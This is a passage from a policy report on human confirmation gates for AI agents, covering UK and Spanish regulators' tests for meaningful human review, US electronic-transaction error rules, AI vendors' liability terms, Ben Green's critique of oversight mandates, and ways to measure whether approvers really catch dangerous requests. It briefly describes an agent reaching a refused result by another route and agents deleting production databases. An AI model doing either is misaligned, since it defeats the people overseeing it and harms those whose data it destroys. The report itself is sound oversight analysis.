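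Regulators therefore have to decide what counts as taking part. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), requires someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a more detailed test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The left column of the table summarises the ICO's criteria, and the right column applies them to a confirmation gate.

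| The reviewer should | At a confirmation gate |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | The harness holds the action until the approver answers |
| Be able to influence the outcome | After a refusal, the agent can't do the same thing by another route |
| Have the discretion and authority to change the decision | An employee can refuse without asking a manager |
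| Have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks | The approver can tell what the command would do |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | The request shows the important facts, and the approver considers them |

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens long before any decision. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

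The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the same idea to recruitment software. Most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that some decisions were in practice solely automated. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

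So the same approver can properly review one request and rubber-stamp the next. If an agent drafts 40 rejection emails and a manager selects "approve all" after reading three, approval of the other 37 would probably fail the test. That wouldn't automatically make the rejections unlawful. In the UK, the employer would have to provide safeguards, including a way for candidates to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The EU's rules may also change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR in October 2026.

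The test applies only to decisions about a person, so it doesn't cover most of this report's main examples, such as deleting a database or releasing software. It is still useful to anyone designing a gate, but it is based on the reviewer's position and conduct and sets no minimum catch rate. A trained, independent and conscientious approver could therefore pass it and still miss most dangerous requests.

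### Undoing a mistaken order in the United States

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, including an ordinary online shop. Such a program is legally a tool of whoever uses it. If a company's computer automatically orders goods when stock runs low, the order counts as the company's own.

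The act also lets people undo some mistakes. Under Arizona's version (Arizona Legislature, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*), an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent may undo the result if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it.

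Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a wholesaler's website, and the site accepts the order immediately. The shopper can cancel if they meet the rule's other conditions. If the site had first asked the shopper to review and confirm the order, they would lose this right, although the general law of mistake might still help. The rule gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen, but the screen shifts the risk to the person who clicks through it.

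The rule fits AI agents less well. If the shopper's own agent enters 1,000, the shopper didn't make the error, so this protection probably doesn't apply. If the agent proposes 1,000 and the shopper approves it without noticing, a court would have to decide whose error it was. It would also have to decide whether a prompt from the shopper's own software counts, since the rule depends on whether the seller's system offered a chance to correct the mistake.

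Another part of the act may become more useful as agents make more purchases. If the two sides agree on a procedure for detecting errors, and one side skips a check that would have caught the error, the side that followed the procedure can undo the transaction. A merchant that agreed to compare each order with the buyer's signed approval but didn't could lose the sale.

### What contracts add

AI companies' terms tend to make users responsible for checking the AI's work. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, users had to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate. The terms also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. They predate OpenAI's Operator agent and refer to output more than to actions. But under a similar clause today, a recorded approval would help the company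 show that the user had a chance to review the action.

Such limits are tiny compared with the cost of a lost production database. They also bind only the user and the AI company. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can still bring a claim against the business that used the agent, and that business may be unable to recover its loss from the developer. However, a seller's terms can't exclude the right to undo an error under the electronic-transactions act.

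Companies can also promote a system's autonomy while leaving responsibility with the user. Elish's example is Tesla, which in 2015 proposed that drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. That year, Elon Musk said drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility".

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

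Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability when the systems cause harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't do well. The policies also made flawed systems seem acceptable, because officials could point to the person overseeing them.

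Confirmation gates carry the same danger if a company relies on them to allow actions it would otherwise block, such as deletions from a live database.

Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency goes ahead. The AI Act partly avoids Green's criticism, because adding a person doesn't exempt a system from the rules for high-risk AI. The criticism applies more to data-protection law, where human involvement takes a decision outside the restrictions, which makes the test for token involvement especially important.

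A defender of oversight can reply that without the requirement, the flawed system might still run, with nobody able to refuse its decisions. Also, Green studied government algorithms, where an official typically has to judge a prediction about a stranger. Someone confirming their own payment has an easier task and knows whom they meant to pay, which the software may not.

This reply is convincing when the actions are few, clearly described and personally requested by the approver, but it is a weak defence of a gate that sends an employee hundreds of technical commands to approve. For that kind of gate, Green's demand for evidence seems right, and an organisation that can't provide the evidence should restrict what the agent can do.

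### Showing that approvals are real

Regulators suggest first checking how often reviewers agree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the output. A brochure from Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre, also recommends recording why reviewers accepted or rejected the output. These records can identify reviewers who need closer scrutiny, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors.

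A better measure is the difference between the approval rates for good and bad requests, which an organisation can estimate with test requests. If an approver accepts 97% of both, the difference is zero and their decisions don't depend on the danger. For the first group in Yan's study, the difference was about 54 percentage points.

An organisation would need 14 tests in a row without a miss to show with 95% confidence that an approver catches more than 80% of dangerous requests. At one test a week, that takes more than three months. Showing a rate above 90% would take 29 tests in a row without a miss. An approver whose true catch rate was 60% would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing all 14 tests. Testing a whole team is faster, but it gives only an average, which can hide someone who approves everything.

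The organisation also needs to check what happens after a refusal. If the agent gets the same result another way, or a manager routinely overrules the approver, the approver has no real influence, however carefully they review each request. Complaints about delays after refusals can have the same effect over time, because approvers learn which answer their managers want.

Finally, the log should record the approver's name, the time, exactly what the screen showed, how long the approver had it open and how many requests they had answered earlier that day. An investigator could then distinguish a careless approval of a clear request from the approval of an unreadable request by someone who had already answered many others that day.
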